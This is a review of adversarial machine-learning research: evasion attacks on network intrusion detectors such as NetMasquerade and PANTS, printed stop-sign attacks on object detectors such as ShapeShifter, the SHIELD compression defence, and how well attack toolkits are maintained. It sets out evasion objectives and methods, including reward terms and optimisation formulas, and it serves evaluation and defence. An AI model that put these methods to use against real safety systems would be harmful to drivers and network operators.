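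The added delays reduced the floods' bandwidth, which the team considered acceptable because the slowdown stayed within the attacker's limit. But a flood of 10,000 packets a second that takes five times as long sends only 2,000 a second, and a larger server might cope with that. Whether a change to such an attack is "function-preserving" therefore depends on how much the attack can slow down and still work.

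#### Retraining and removing features

The team retrained the detector on the generated feature vectors, labelled as malicious, with a small and unstable effect. They suggest that retraining makes those target vectors harder to generate but leaves the weak features in place for an attacker to exploit. Kitsune's design may also have contributed, because the detector normally learns only from benign traffic.

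In a defence that worked better, the team simulated the attack and removed the 20% of features that it moved most successfully towards the targets. According to the paper, this cut evasion by more than 50% in most cases and changed the F-measure on ordinary traffic by no more than 5%. An attacker who learned which features remained could aim at those, so the gain might shrink over time.

### Retraining on valid packets

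*Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2024) suggests that retraining fails partly because defenders train on the wrong examples. PANTS, a tool from Princeton University, is for network operators who want to test their own classifiers, so it assumes full access to the model. Jin and Apostolaki presented it at USENIX Security in 2025.

PANTS first uses a standard method to find features that would mislead the classifier. It then passes them to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical conditions. The conditions describe how the classifier calculates its features, what the attacker can change and what valid traffic looks like. For example, a computer can't acknowledge a packet before the other side has sent it. If the solver finds no packets that match all the desired features, PANTS drops some of them and tries again, keeping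 the ones that most mislead the classifier.

The conditions can also ensure that the traffic still serves its purpose. Jin and Apostolaki give the example of an internet call disguised as web browsing by delaying its packets. The delays might fool the classifier, but they would also make the call unusable.

Across three classifiers, PANTS succeeded in a median of 35.31% of cases, 70% more often than Amoeba and about twice as often as BAP, another white-box attack. In one example, a classifier picks out online games and sends them over a faster route. PANTS misled versions built with three kinds of neural network 81%, 94% and 99.8% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about intrusion detectors, because a company that wants its app to pass for a game has more freedom to alter its traffic than an attacker whose traffic has to harm a victim.

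Jin and Apostolaki then trained the classifiers repeatedly on the packets PANTS had found. This raised robustness by 52.7% without reducing accuracy, and robustness also improved against attackers with abilities not covered in training. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses feature vectors without checking that any traffic could produce them, reduced accuracy and added little robustness.

This fits the weak result Han and colleagues got from retraining, since they also trained on generated feature vectors. A classifier plausibly gains little from learning to reject traffic that can't exist, and doing so may make it less accurate on traffic that can. But the two studies used different targets, and nobody has shown that training Kitsune on valid altered packets would help as much.

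### Learning from blocked packets

NetMasquerade, which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2026, is the most successful of these attacks against a range of intrusion detectors. In *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who knows neither the model nor its features but can tell whether traffic gets through.

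In one attack scenario, the detector sits at the entrance to the victim's network and drops traffic it considers malicious. The attacker sends harmless test traffic with the same sizes and timing as the planned attack. A reply from inside the network suggests that the detector let the test traffic pass, so each test serves as one query to the detector.

NetMasquerade combines a model and an agent. The model learned from more than a million flows of ordinary internet traffic to fill in missing packet sizes and delays, much as a language model fills in missing words. The agent learns by trial and error where to change a flow. At each step it picks either an existing packet to retime or a place to insert a new one, and the model supplies a value typical of benign traffic. The agent makes at most ten changes to a flow.

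The agent's reward for each step is

*r* = *r*_E + β*r*_D + γ*r*_M

where *r*_E is the rise in the share of the original packets that get through and *r*_D is always −1, so that every change has a cost. The last term, *r*_M, depends on the attack. For a flood, it reflects the sending rate. If a change raises the share of packets that get through from 20% to 50%, and β is 0.01, the reward before the last term is 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.29. A change that achieves nothing earns −0.01, which teaches the agent to stop early.

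Liu and colleagues tested 12 kinds of attack on six detectors.

| Detector | Random delays and added packets | Traffic Manipulator | NetMasquerade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 52% | 58% | 99% |
| FlowLens | 53% | 40% | 97% |
| NetBeacon | 39% | 48% | 98% |
| Recurrent neural network | 45% | 27% | 98% |

The figures are averages over the 12 attacks. They count every undetected malicious flow, including any that the detector missed before the traffic was altered, so they may overstate the evasion rate. The overstatement is probably small for at least some combinations. In several of them, random delays alone left fewer than 1% of flows undetected, so the detector probably missed few of the unaltered flows.

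For Kitsune, Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 91.8% in their table and 99.1% in their text. The table is more likely to be right, because only 91.8% produces their reported overall average of 96.65%.

Random changes did surprisingly well, getting about half of the flows past some detectors. Traffic Manipulator did worse than random changes on two of the four detectors in the table. It was at a disadvantage because it still planned its changes using Kitsune's features. This suggests that an attack planned around one detector's features may transfer poorly to another.

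#### The cost of feedback

NetMasquerade queries the detector during training and can then alter new flows without further queries. Against NetBeacon, it reached 36% of its final success rate with 200 queries, 70% with 500 and 89% with 1,000. Performance usually levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 queries. When 5% of the detector's answers were wrong, the success rate fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points.

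Liu and colleagues argue that this many tests would not stand out in the traffic of a busy data centre. Their argument assumes that the detector drops suspicious packets but keeps accepting traffic from the same address, since blocking an address could cut off many legitimate users who share it. If the detector only alerted an analyst, the attacker could not see the result of each test, and the same training would not work.

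There is also less evidence than in the earlier study that the altered attacks still do harm. NetMasquerade does not change the contents of the original packets, which should preserve attacks that depend on content. For two kinds of flood, Liu and colleagues compared bandwidth before and after the alteration and found almost no difference.

#### Guarantees measured in the wrong space

The team also tried the attack on BARS, a defence that adds noise to features to certify that a detector's verdict won't change if they move less than a certain distance. NetMasquerade still succeeded at a high rate, because inserting a few packets moved the features beyond that distance. On some data it succeeded more often than without the defence, probably because the noise made the detector less accurate. The certificates for Windows malware had the same weakness.

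Liu and colleagues suggest certifying a number of inserted packets instead. They also propose retraining on altered traffic and randomly varying the model, but they tested none of the three. In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer certified robustness for traffic classifiers, with a method they say applies to many models and ways of representing flows.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

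*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese et al., 2021) examines what a real attacker can do. As Nassiri et al. (2026) summarise it in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, the paper criticises many evaluations of intrusion detectors for assuming unrealistic attackers.

Han and colleagues had listed similar impractical assumptions in earlier attacks. Some attacks assumed the attacker knew the model's parameters or scores, although intruders rarely have access to a company's detector. Others let the attacker edit feature values directly, which would require control of the detector's software. Many set no limit on added traffic or delay.

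Jin and Apostolaki reply that defenders should prepare for the worst case rather than rely on secrecy. They point out that attacks without inside knowledge find some of the same weaknesses, but less often. Zolbayar (2022), in *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*, found this pattern in two neural-network detectors. The average success rate was 99% with full knowledge, 85% for a black-box attacker and 70% for one under tighter restrictions.

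The reply is convincing about what an attacker might know, but it doesn't justify letting the simulated attacker make impossible changes to traffic. A real attacker may one day obtain a copy of the detector, so a white-box test covers a situation that could occur. But no attacker can send four packets that total 800 bytes and average 350, since their average must be 200. A test that allows such changes goes beyond the worst case, and its success rate may reflect weaknesses that nobody can exploit.

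Nassiri et al. change features without checking whether any traffic could produce them, so they describe the result as a weakness of the model and do not claim that an attacker could send such traffic.

Realistic limits on what the attacker knows also hinder some attacks far more than others. In the tests on Kitsune, the evasion rate fell by 16 percentage points for Mirai and by 62 for the port scan when the attacker did not know the features. An operator who tested only against an attacker who knows the features would think the two attacks about equally dangerous.

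*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) points out that attacks that make no queries still depend on a surrogate or a model of benign traffic, which the attacker has to train on data representative of the victim's network. An outsider may not have such data. Researchers often take the attacker's benign traffic and the detector's training traffic from the same dataset, which makes the attack easier than it would be in practice.

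### How datasets distort the results

Most of these figures are based on a few public recordings, including CIC-IDS2017. Errors in their labels affect both a detector's accuracy and its apparent robustness.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 flows labelled malicious, but 100 of them are harmless software updates that the attacking computer happened to download. A detector catches 855 of the 900 real attack flows and correctly passes the updates. Its true detection rate is 95%, but a tester who trusts the labels would calculate 85.5%. An attacker then alters the traffic and gets 90 of the 855 detected flows through, an evasion rate of 10.5%. A tester who counts every "malicious" flow that passes would also include the 45 attack flows the detector had already missed and the 100 updates, and report 23.5%.

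The error is harder to notice if the detector learned from the same faulty labels. The detector may then flag the updates as well, which raises its measured detection rate to 95.5%. If the alterations change the verdict on 90 attack flows and 80 updates, the measured evasion rate is 170 out of 955, or 17.8%, and almost half of those evasions are harmless updates. Training on attack flows wrongly labelled benign teaches the detector to ignore attacks, much as poisoning would. If the detector catches such flows anyway, it appears to raise false alarms.

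Even a correctly labelled recording can give misleading test results if the attack traffic differs from the benign traffic for some accidental reason. If all the attacks come from one computer, a detector may learn to recognise a setting peculiar to that computer and score very well on the recording. The detector will then look extremely fragile if an alteration happens to change that setting, and robust if it doesn't. Neither result is a good guide to how the detector would perform on another network.

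Mixing datasets can create such differences. Liu and colleagues had too little benign traffic to train detectors on the four botnets, so they added traffic from an internet backbone. A detector could learn to tell backbone traffic from traffic on the network where the botnets were recorded. NetMasquerade's model of benign traffic was also built from that backbone's traffic, recorded at the same monitoring point two months earlier, which might have helped the attack. But the attack was about as successful on the other eight kinds of traffic, so this probably does not explain the main result.

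The proportion of attack traffic matters too. In Han and colleagues' distributed-flood test, 9,966 of the 10,000 packets were malicious, so a detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 99.7%. With only 34 benign packets, one false alarm gives a false positive rate of 2.9%, so the test can't measure false positive rates as low as a working network needs. The paper reports a precision of 94% for Kitsune on this attack, which the team must have measured on a different mix of packets.

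Two studies that use the same dataset may not test the same attacks. Han and colleagues took a port scan, password guessing and a distributed flood from CIC-IDS2017. *PLAA* (2026), which alters packets to change flow features, used slow denial-of-service attacks and password guessing. It left out some attacks because the dataset has too few examples of them, and fast floods because they don't need to avoid detection.

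Testing on a second network would expose many of these problems, but few evaluations do this for altered traffic. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* examines both evasion and transfer between datasets, but it tests evasion on only one dataset. A detector that resists altered traffic in that test might do so because of a quirk in how that dataset was recorded.

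## ShapeShifter: printed stop signs that mislead an object detector

ShapeShifter is an attack that changes the pattern on a stop sign so that an object detector misses the sign or mislabels it. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Intel published it in 2018, and MLsploit includes it as a module. The attacker controls only the printed sign. It has to mislead the detector from most of the distances and angles at which a car might approach it, and people must still recognise it as a stop sign.

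### Why a detector is harder to mislead than a classifier

*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) targeted Faster R-CNN, which it described as one of the best general object detectors of the time. The detector works in two stages. First, a region proposal network draws boxes around parts of the image that may contain an object of any kind. A classifier then labels the contents of each box, and another component corrects the box's position.

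An image classifier gives one label to the whole image, so an attack has to change only that label. With Faster R-CNN, several boxes of different sizes and shapes may cover the same sign, and the detector still finds the sign if it labels just one of them correctly, so an attack has to work on all of them at once. If an attack misled the detector 90% of the time in each of ten boxes, and the results were independent, it would succeed in all ten only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. Real boxes overlap, so their errors tend to coincide and the true figure would be higher.

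### The dispute of 2017

At first it was unclear whether a printed sign could mislead an object detector. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued in July that such signs were unlikely to matter for cars. They computed altered versions of 100 photos of stop signs taken from a car, to mislead YOLO, a detector that predicts boxes and labels in a single pass. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, to imitate full-size signs a few metres away.

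YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints at 0.5 metres and 28% at 1.5 metres. The attack that worked best at close range cut detection to 29% at 0.5 metres but barely changed it at 1.5 metres, where YOLO still detected 27%. Lu and colleagues concluded that an approaching car would recognise the sign in most frames.

The evidence for this was limited. YOLO already missed most unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so the attack could cause few additional misses. The attacks also computed each pattern for a single photo, without any step to keep it effective at other distances.

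Another team, led by Ivan Evtimov, then made posters and stickers that caused classifiers to mislabel stop signs from a range of distances and angles. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested YOLO and Faster R-CNN on that team's photos and videos in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

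They attributed the difference to cropping. Evtimov's team had cut each sign out of the image and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it, which removes most of the effect of distance and position. A detector has to locate the sign itself, and the box it draws rarely fits exactly. By a common standard, a box is correct if it shares with the true box at least half the area the two cover together. If a sign is 100 pixels wide and high, a box of the right size can be 33 pixels too far to one side and still count as correct, since it shares 6,700 of 13,300 square pixels. A pattern would have to mislead the classifier despite such shifts.

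This experiment is good evidence that results on cropped images overstated the threat to detectors, but only weak evidence that detectors resist physical attacks, because nobody had designed those signs to mislead a detector. Lu and colleagues claimed only that no one had yet shown that a physical attack on a detector was possible.

By December 2017, three of the four, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, had found one themselves. For *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), they filmed stop signs as the camera approached and searched for a single pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score across frames from 12 videos. They printed three patterns, stuck them to a real sign and drove past it, with an ordinary sign standing nearby.

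| Printed pattern | Frames in which Faster R-CNN detected the altered sign | Frames in which it detected the ordinary sign |
|---|---|---|
| First | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Third, with the most extreme changes | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

The ordinary sign was harder to detect because it was smaller, 20 inches across instead of 30, so the patterns probably had somewhat more effect than the table suggests. Even so, only the third pattern clearly worked. When the team digitally pasted the same three patterns into videos, Faster R-CNN missed nearly all of the altered signs, which means that printing and filming removed much of the effect. Chen and colleagues later objected that people would also have trouble seeing the third sign, because it was so heavily altered and stood out so little from its background.

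### Expectation over transformation

ShapeShifter's main improvement came from a method for image classifiers. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called it expectation over transformation. Instead of optimising a pattern for one image, the attacker applies random changes that imitate different viewing conditions, such as rotation, scaling and lighting, and optimises the average result. In symbols, the attacker looks for the altered image *x*′ that maximises

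E[log *P*(*y*′ | *t*(*x*′))] − λE[*d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*))]

where *t* is a random transformation, E is the average over many of them, and *P* is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label *y*′ that the attacker wants. The second term penalises the visible difference *d* from the original image *x*, with λ setting the size of the penalty.

Suppose one pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 99% at three metres, 5% at six and 2% at nine, while another gives it 60% at all three distances. The average logarithm is −2.31 for the first pattern and −0.51 for the second, so the method ranks the second higher, although the first is better at three metres.

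Athalye and colleagues used the method to 3D-print a toy turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photos from different viewpoints, and as a turtle in only two. A baseball designed to be classified as espresso succeeded in 59 photos. They also found that a pattern generally has to be more visible to work under a wider range of conditions. Similarly, the only printed pattern that worked for Lu, Sibai and Fabry was their most extreme one.

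### ShapeShifter's objective

Chen and colleagues adapted the method to Faster R-CNN, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the model. For a sign meant to receive a particular label, they minimised

E[(1/*m*) Σᵢ *L*ᵢ(*M*ₜ(*x*, tanh(*x*′)), *y*′)] + *c*‖tanh(*x*′) − *x*ₒ‖²

Here *x*′ is the set of numbers the attacker adjusts. The function tanh turns each into a value between −1 and 1, the range for pixels in this model, so the result is always a valid image. The formula has three parts:

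- **Loss over the regions.** *L*ᵢ measures how far the classifier's answer for box *i* is from the target label *y*′, such as "person". The attack averages it over all *m* proposed boxes. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, a common choice, and three boxes give the target 90%, 50% and 10%, their losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. The box that resists most contributes about three quarters of the total, so the next step concentrates on it.
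- **Average over transformations.** *M*ₜ shifts, rotates and scales the sign at random and pastes it onto a background photo *x*. E is the average over many backgrounds and transformations.
- **Penalty on visible change.** The last term adds up the squared differences between the altered sign and an ordinary one, *x*ₒ. A smaller *c* makes change cheaper, so the sign looks stranger but works under more conditions.

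The attacker needs the objective's gradient to minimise it, but one part of Faster R-CNN has no gradient. Before classifying the boxes, the detector discards many that overlap. A tiny change in the image can make a box drop out, so the outcome jumps instead of changing smoothly. At each step, Chen and colleagues ran the first stage normally to get new boxes, then treated the surviving ones as fixed while they computed how to change the sign. This approximation ignores how a change to the sign affects the boxes, but they found that it worked well enough.

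They also changed only the red part of the sign. When they altered the whole sign, making the attack robust required a penalty so small that people found the result hard to recognise. The penalty applies equally to all pixels, but people notice colour changes more on light surfaces than on dark ones. Leaving the white letters intact kept the word legible and allowed larger changes to the red.

### Photos indoors and video from a car

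Chen and colleagues made three kinds of sign: one meant to be detected as a person, one as a sports ball, and one as anything other than a stop sign. They printed a strong and a weak version of each. Indoors, they photographed every sign from the same 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and up to 60° to the side. They ignored detections with a confidence below 30% and counted the label with the highest score.

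| Sign | Labelled as the target | Not labelled as a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Person, strong | 13 of 15 (87%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Sports ball, strong | 6 of 15 (40%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| No target, strong | – | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Person, weak | 2 of 15 (13%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| Sports ball, weak | 4 of 15 (27%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| No target, weak | – | 8 of 15 (53%) |

All three strong signs failed at 60°, an angle the team had not simulated. This illustrates a limit of expectation over transformation, which optimizes a pattern only for the conditions it simulates.

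The percentages also depend on which positions were tested. Eight of the 15 were within 10 feet of the sign, where a car should already have begun to brake. Only three were more than 20 feet away, and at two of those the detector recognised the strong sign with no target as a stop sign.

Counting only the highest-scoring detection also favors the attacker, because a detector can report both a person and a stop sign in the same place. When Chen and colleagues counted any stop-sign detection as a failed attack, the person sign succeeded in 12 photos instead of 14, and the sign with no target succeeded in 10 instead of 11. A car that reacted to every detected stop sign would be slightly harder to deceive than the table suggests.

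For the drive-by tests, the researchers placed each strong sign next to a real one in a parking lot and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet (60 metres) away at 5 to 15 miles per hour. A phone on the windshield recorded the approach, and they ran Faster R-CNN on every frame.

| Sign | Frames | Labelled as the target | Nothing detected | Stop sign detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 190 (47%) | 214 | 1 |
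| Sports ball | 445 | 160 (36%) | 284 | 0 |
| No target | 367 | – | 361 | 0 |

In the sports-ball video, the detector also labelled one frame as both an apple and a sports ball. In six frames, it mistook the sign with no target for a bird.

The detector recognised the real sign in every frame but recognised the altered signs in only one of 1,217 frames. This is much stronger evidence than the December 2017 test, in which the detector often missed the ordinary sign as well. But the frames come from only three drives at one site, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the results could be quite different in other weather or on another road. The detector usually classified the sign made without a target class as a clock indoors, often with 99% confidence, but never did so outdoors.

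The signs were much less effective against other detectors. Chen and colleagues tested seven more models on the indoor photos of the strong signs. Six found a stop sign in all 15 photos of the sign with no target, and the seventh found one in 12. The person sign worked better on these models, but the results varied widely. One version of Faster R-CNN found a stop sign in only one of its 15 photos, while another found one in all 15. An attacker who doesn't know which model a car uses would have much less reason to expect success.

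### Posters and stickers against YOLO v2

At about the same time, members of Evtimov's team, whose earlier signs had failed against detectors, redesigned their attack. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) targeted YOLO v2, which divides an image into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in all. Their attack minimises the highest stop-sign probability in any of these boxes.

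The researchers' first patterns stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the image, as expected from the argument about cropping, so they placed and rotated the sign at random during optimisation. They also favoured smooth patterns, which remain visible from farther away, and colours that a printer can reproduce.

ShapeShifter tested a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers. Video recording started 30 feet away and continued until the sign left the picture. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

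| Sign | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The attack used only YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN results measure transfer. It appears to transfer better than ShapeShifter, partly because of the confidence threshold. Eykholt and colleagues used Faster R-CNN's default of 80%, so they counted a stop sign detected with 60% confidence as missed, while Chen and colleagues would have counted it as detected. Eykholt and colleagues also don't report how often either detector missed an ordinary sign under the same conditions. Their figures may therefore include frames in which the detector would have missed any stop sign, so they aren't evasion rates in the usual sense.

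In a preliminary test of the opposite attack, the team put stickers on a wall and a cupboard to make YOLO v2 detect stop signs that did not exist. The model detected a stop sign in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

Together with ShapeShifter, these tests showed that a printed sign can mislead a standard detector. Lu and colleagues were right that detectors are harder to attack than classifiers and that small changes are lost when a camera photographs the sign, but the title of their first paper wrongly suggested that there was no need to worry.

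A per-frame miss rate doesn't show how much a driver should worry, because a car doesn't act on single frames. Suppose a detector misses a sign in 72.5% of frames, independently each time, and a car stops only if it detects the sign enough times within a given ten frames. The car would have a 55% chance of stopping if it needed at least three detections, but only a 3% chance if it needed six. Real misses tend to come in runs, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Eykholt and colleagues tested only the detector and left the effect on a complete driving system as an open question. Chen and colleagues also noted that many real systems probably don't use a general-purpose detector trained to recognise objects such as sports balls.

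*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker could more easily cover a stop sign with a bag or knock it over. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since some blow over in the wind. This is a good argument against treating printed signs as the main danger to such cars, but it applies less to attacks that create false signs, or to signs that a passer-by would not think to report.

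### SHIELD: compression as a defence

MLsploit's SHIELD module defends image classifiers rather than object detectors, usually against small digital changes to the pixels. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues based it on JPEG, the common format for compressed photos (*SHIELD*, 2018).

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the amount of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, with larger steps for fine patterns because people barely notice them. If the step is 16, for example, an amount changed from 0 to 7 rounds back to 0. Small adversarial changes often consist of fine patterns, so this rounding can remove them.

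SHIELD adds two measures to plain compression. First, it retrains the classifier on compressed images, so that compression reduces its accuracy less. It trains four versions of the classifier, each at a different quality level, and they vote on the label. Second, it picks one of the four levels at random for each block of the image, so an attacker can't predict exactly how the image will change.

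Das and colleagues tested SHIELD on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 kinds of object. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows what share of the accuracy lost to the attack was restored by SHIELD.

| Attack | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with SHIELD | Lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 72.1% | – |
| DeepFool | 9.8% | 71.9% | 94% |
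| Carlini-Wagner | 10.3% | 71.9% | 94% |
| Iterative fast gradient | 7.5% | 65.6% | 85% |
| Fast gradient | 18.4% | 59.3% | 71% |

According to the abstract, the team's approaches eliminate up to 94% of "black-box" attacks and 98% of "gray-box" attacks. Both figures appear to be best-case restored accuracy rather than the share of attacks stopped. Against DeepFool, SHIELD reached 94%. Plain JPEG compression, without retraining or random quality levels, reached 98% at the lightest compression tested.

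The attacker was also unusually weak in both settings. For the 98% result, the attacker knew everything about the original classifier but did not know about the compression. For the 94% result, the attacker had the original classifier but not the retrained versions, which is still more than a black-box attacker usually knows. The attacker did not try to make the changes survive JPEG in either case. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for the smallest change that works, so even slight compression can undo it.

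### Attacks that expect the compression

Knowing about the compression helps an attacker a lot. In the example above, the attacker could choose a change of 9 instead of 7, which would round up to 16 and become stronger. Rounding has no useful gradient, but an attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation. Das and colleagues mentioned this method and another that ignores the compression when computing the gradient, but they did not test SHIELD against either.

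A year later, three of SHIELD's developers from Georgia Tech and two from Intel did so with another Intel researcher. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) used a smooth approximation of JPEG and averaged the attack over the four quality levels and the four classifiers. This is essentially expectation over transformation, with compression levels in place of distances and angles. Choosing the quality at random offers little protection against an attack optimized for all four levels.

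The test used 1,000 images and allowed each pixel to change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack's target was the label to which the classifier gave the lowest probability.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy with SHIELD | Images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% | – |
| Type of classifier only | 38.1% | 0% |
| Type of classifier and the defence | 21.4% | 0% |
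| Everything | 1.7% | 64.3% |

An attacker with full knowledge left only 17 of the 1,000 images correctly classified. An attacker with just one of the four classifiers could reduce accuracy to about 20%. Training the four separately, instead of starting from the same model, cut the share of images given the attacker's label to 48.9%. Accuracy was still only 2.2%, so separate training helped only against an attacker who needed a particular wrong label.

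These changes were larger than those in the original tests, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The rows of the table can be compared with each other, and they show that much of SHIELD's protection depended on the attacker's ignorance.

Cornelius and colleagues also found a fault in the original evaluation. The software cropped every image to its centre before classifying it, a step intended only for training, and the attacks were designed without taking the cropping into account. Further experiments showed that the cropping contributed significantly to the published robustness.

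Compression would probably do little against a printed sign, even without an adaptive attacker, because a pattern that still works after printing, filming and a change of distance can't depend on very fine detail. Lu, Sibai and Fabry tried two similar defences, shrinking and re-enlarging the image, and smoothing it. Both restored detection of all ten signs altered for a single image. But Faster R-CNN detected the most effective printed sign in 37% of frames without a defence, 34% after resizing and 41% after smoothing.

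### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

The physical tests described here date from 2017 and 2018, so they can't show how detectors in use in 2025 and 2026 would fare. A sign printed for the 2018 version of Faster R-CNN might well fail against a newer model, because it transferred poorly to other models of its time. The newer model could still be vulnerable to a sign optimised for it.

Research on physical attacks continued after ShapeShifter. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues reviewed 94 attacks on tasks ranging from sign detection to face recognition and called for standard benchmarks. In *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025), Yan and Yin reviewed a decade of attacks and defences and still considered adversarial examples a huge risk for automated driving. Neither review's overall assessment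 gives a measured failure rate for current detectors, so how well they withstand physical attacks remains uncertain on this evidence.

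## What happens when evaluation tools stop being maintained

An unmaintained tool receives no fixes or updates, even if people can still download it. In *Unpacking the AI Adversarial Toolkit* (October 2022), the security company HiddenLayer reviewed more than a dozen tools for attacking machine-learning models. It wrote that MLsploit did not appear to have been developed as actively as the other frameworks, but gave no dates or counts to support this.

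### The evidence on MLsploit

The public record fits HiddenLayer's impression but doesn't prove that anyone abandoned the project. The newest publications that Das and colleagues list on the project site date from 2019. The last item on the news page of ISTC-ARSA, the research centre behind MLsploit, is the announcement of the KDD abstract on 11 June 2019. Neither page includes a statement that the work has ended.

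The code is still public. In March 2026, Das and colleagues had eight repositories on GitHub, and none was marked as archived (read-only). AVPASS has a separate repository, which ISTC-ARSA opened in September 2017. It had 78 commits by September 2025, and Jung and colleagues still invited contributions there.

It is also unclear when the centre's funding ends, since Georgia Tech's 2016 announcement gives the size of Intel's gift but no end date. According to the announcement, four professors and six students were to do the work. Students graduate, so a tool built this way can lose most of the people who understand its code within a few years, even if the funding continues.

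In an article about Intel's 2019 award to Polo Chau, Georgia Tech said the centre had operated for three years. Chau referred to "the initial ARSA project" and said that Intel funds different centres periodically, which suggests that a first phase had ended by then. Some of the team's work continued under new funding because Intel and Georgia Tech joined Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Their first task was to make object detectors check whether what they detect is consistent across space, time and meaning.

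Judging by the team's news page, they probably stopped developing MLsploit around 2019, when they turned to other projects. But programmers often fix bugs without announcing it, so the dates of the last code changes and replies to bug reports would be much better evidence.

### How the other tools have fared

The tools most often compared with MLsploit serve different purposes. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), CleverHans and Foolbox are libraries of attacks that researchers call from their own code. Counterfit is a command-line program that runs attacks from other libraries. Armory is a testbed that runs a complete experiment from a file specifying the attack, the data and the defence. NIST, the US standards agency, has its own testbed, Dioptra.

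Most of the activity dates below come from Ecosyste.ms, which collects data on open-source software. The dates for ART come from the *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page on pepy.tech, which counts downloads, and from OpenTrain, which rates the code released with research papers. A push is any upload of changes to a repository, however small. A dash marks an unconfirmed entry.

| Tool | Owner | Known funder | First public | Latest release | Last push | Archived? | Checked |
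|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLsploit | Georgia Tech and Intel | Intel | 2019 | – | – | No notice | March 2026 |
| AVPASS | Georgia Tech | Intel | 2017 | – | – | No notice | September 2025 |
| ART | Linux Foundation, originally IBM | IBM, DARPA | 2018 | 1.20.1, July 2025 | December 2025 | – | June 2026 |
| Counterfit | Microsoft | Microsoft | 2021 | 1.1.0 | October 2023 | No notice in April 2026 | March 2025 |
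| CleverHans | University of Toronto group | – | 2016 | 4.0.0 | April 2024 | No | September 2025 |
| Foolbox | Its academic developers | – | 2017 | 3.3.4, about 2024 | December 2025 | No, as of May 2025 | June 2026 |
| Armory | Two Six | DARPA | About 2019 | 0.19.2 | January 2024 | Sources conflict | August 2025 |
| armory-library | Two Six | DARPA | 2023 | 24.6.1 | July 2025 | No | July 2025 |

MalwareGym, secml-malware and Dioptra are not in the table because their recent activity is unconfirmed. HiddenLayer describes MalwareRL as a continuation of MalwareGym, with three target classifiers instead of one and files for running it in a container.

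Several of the tools without recent updates are popular, so interest in a tool doesn't ensure that someone will maintain it. Ecosyste.ms counted about 6,350 GitHub users who had starred (bookmarked) CleverHans and 140 people who had contributed code to it, but its last push was 17 months old when the service checked.

#### Why silence is hard to interpret

Automated checks differ in how long a tool can be inactive before it counts as unmaintained. The OpenSSF Scorecard, a widely used set of security checks for open-source projects, looks at the last 90 days. According to Ecosyste.ms, it gave CleverHans zero out of ten for maintenance in August 2025 because it found no changes and no activity on bug reports in that period. OpenTrain flags a project after 12 months without a push.

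Foolbox would have failed by both measures in the spring of 2025. When Ecosyste.ms checked it that May, the last push was 13 months old. A later Ecosyste.ms check found a push from December 2025, so the developers had not abandoned it. ART, the most active of the older libraries, had gone about six months without a push when OpenTrain checked in June 2026.

A small library that does one job well may need few changes. Whether anyone fixes it when it breaks matters more, and users can't tell that from an inactive repository until something breaks.

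Archive status can be unreliable too. According to a mirror copy of the documentation for *Armory-library*, Two Six archived the original Armory repository "sometime in 2024", after the GARD programme ended. But when Ecosyste.ms checked the repository in August 2025, GitHub's data still listed it as not archived. Perhaps Two Six had announced that it was archiving the repository but never did so, or the copied GitHub data was out of date.

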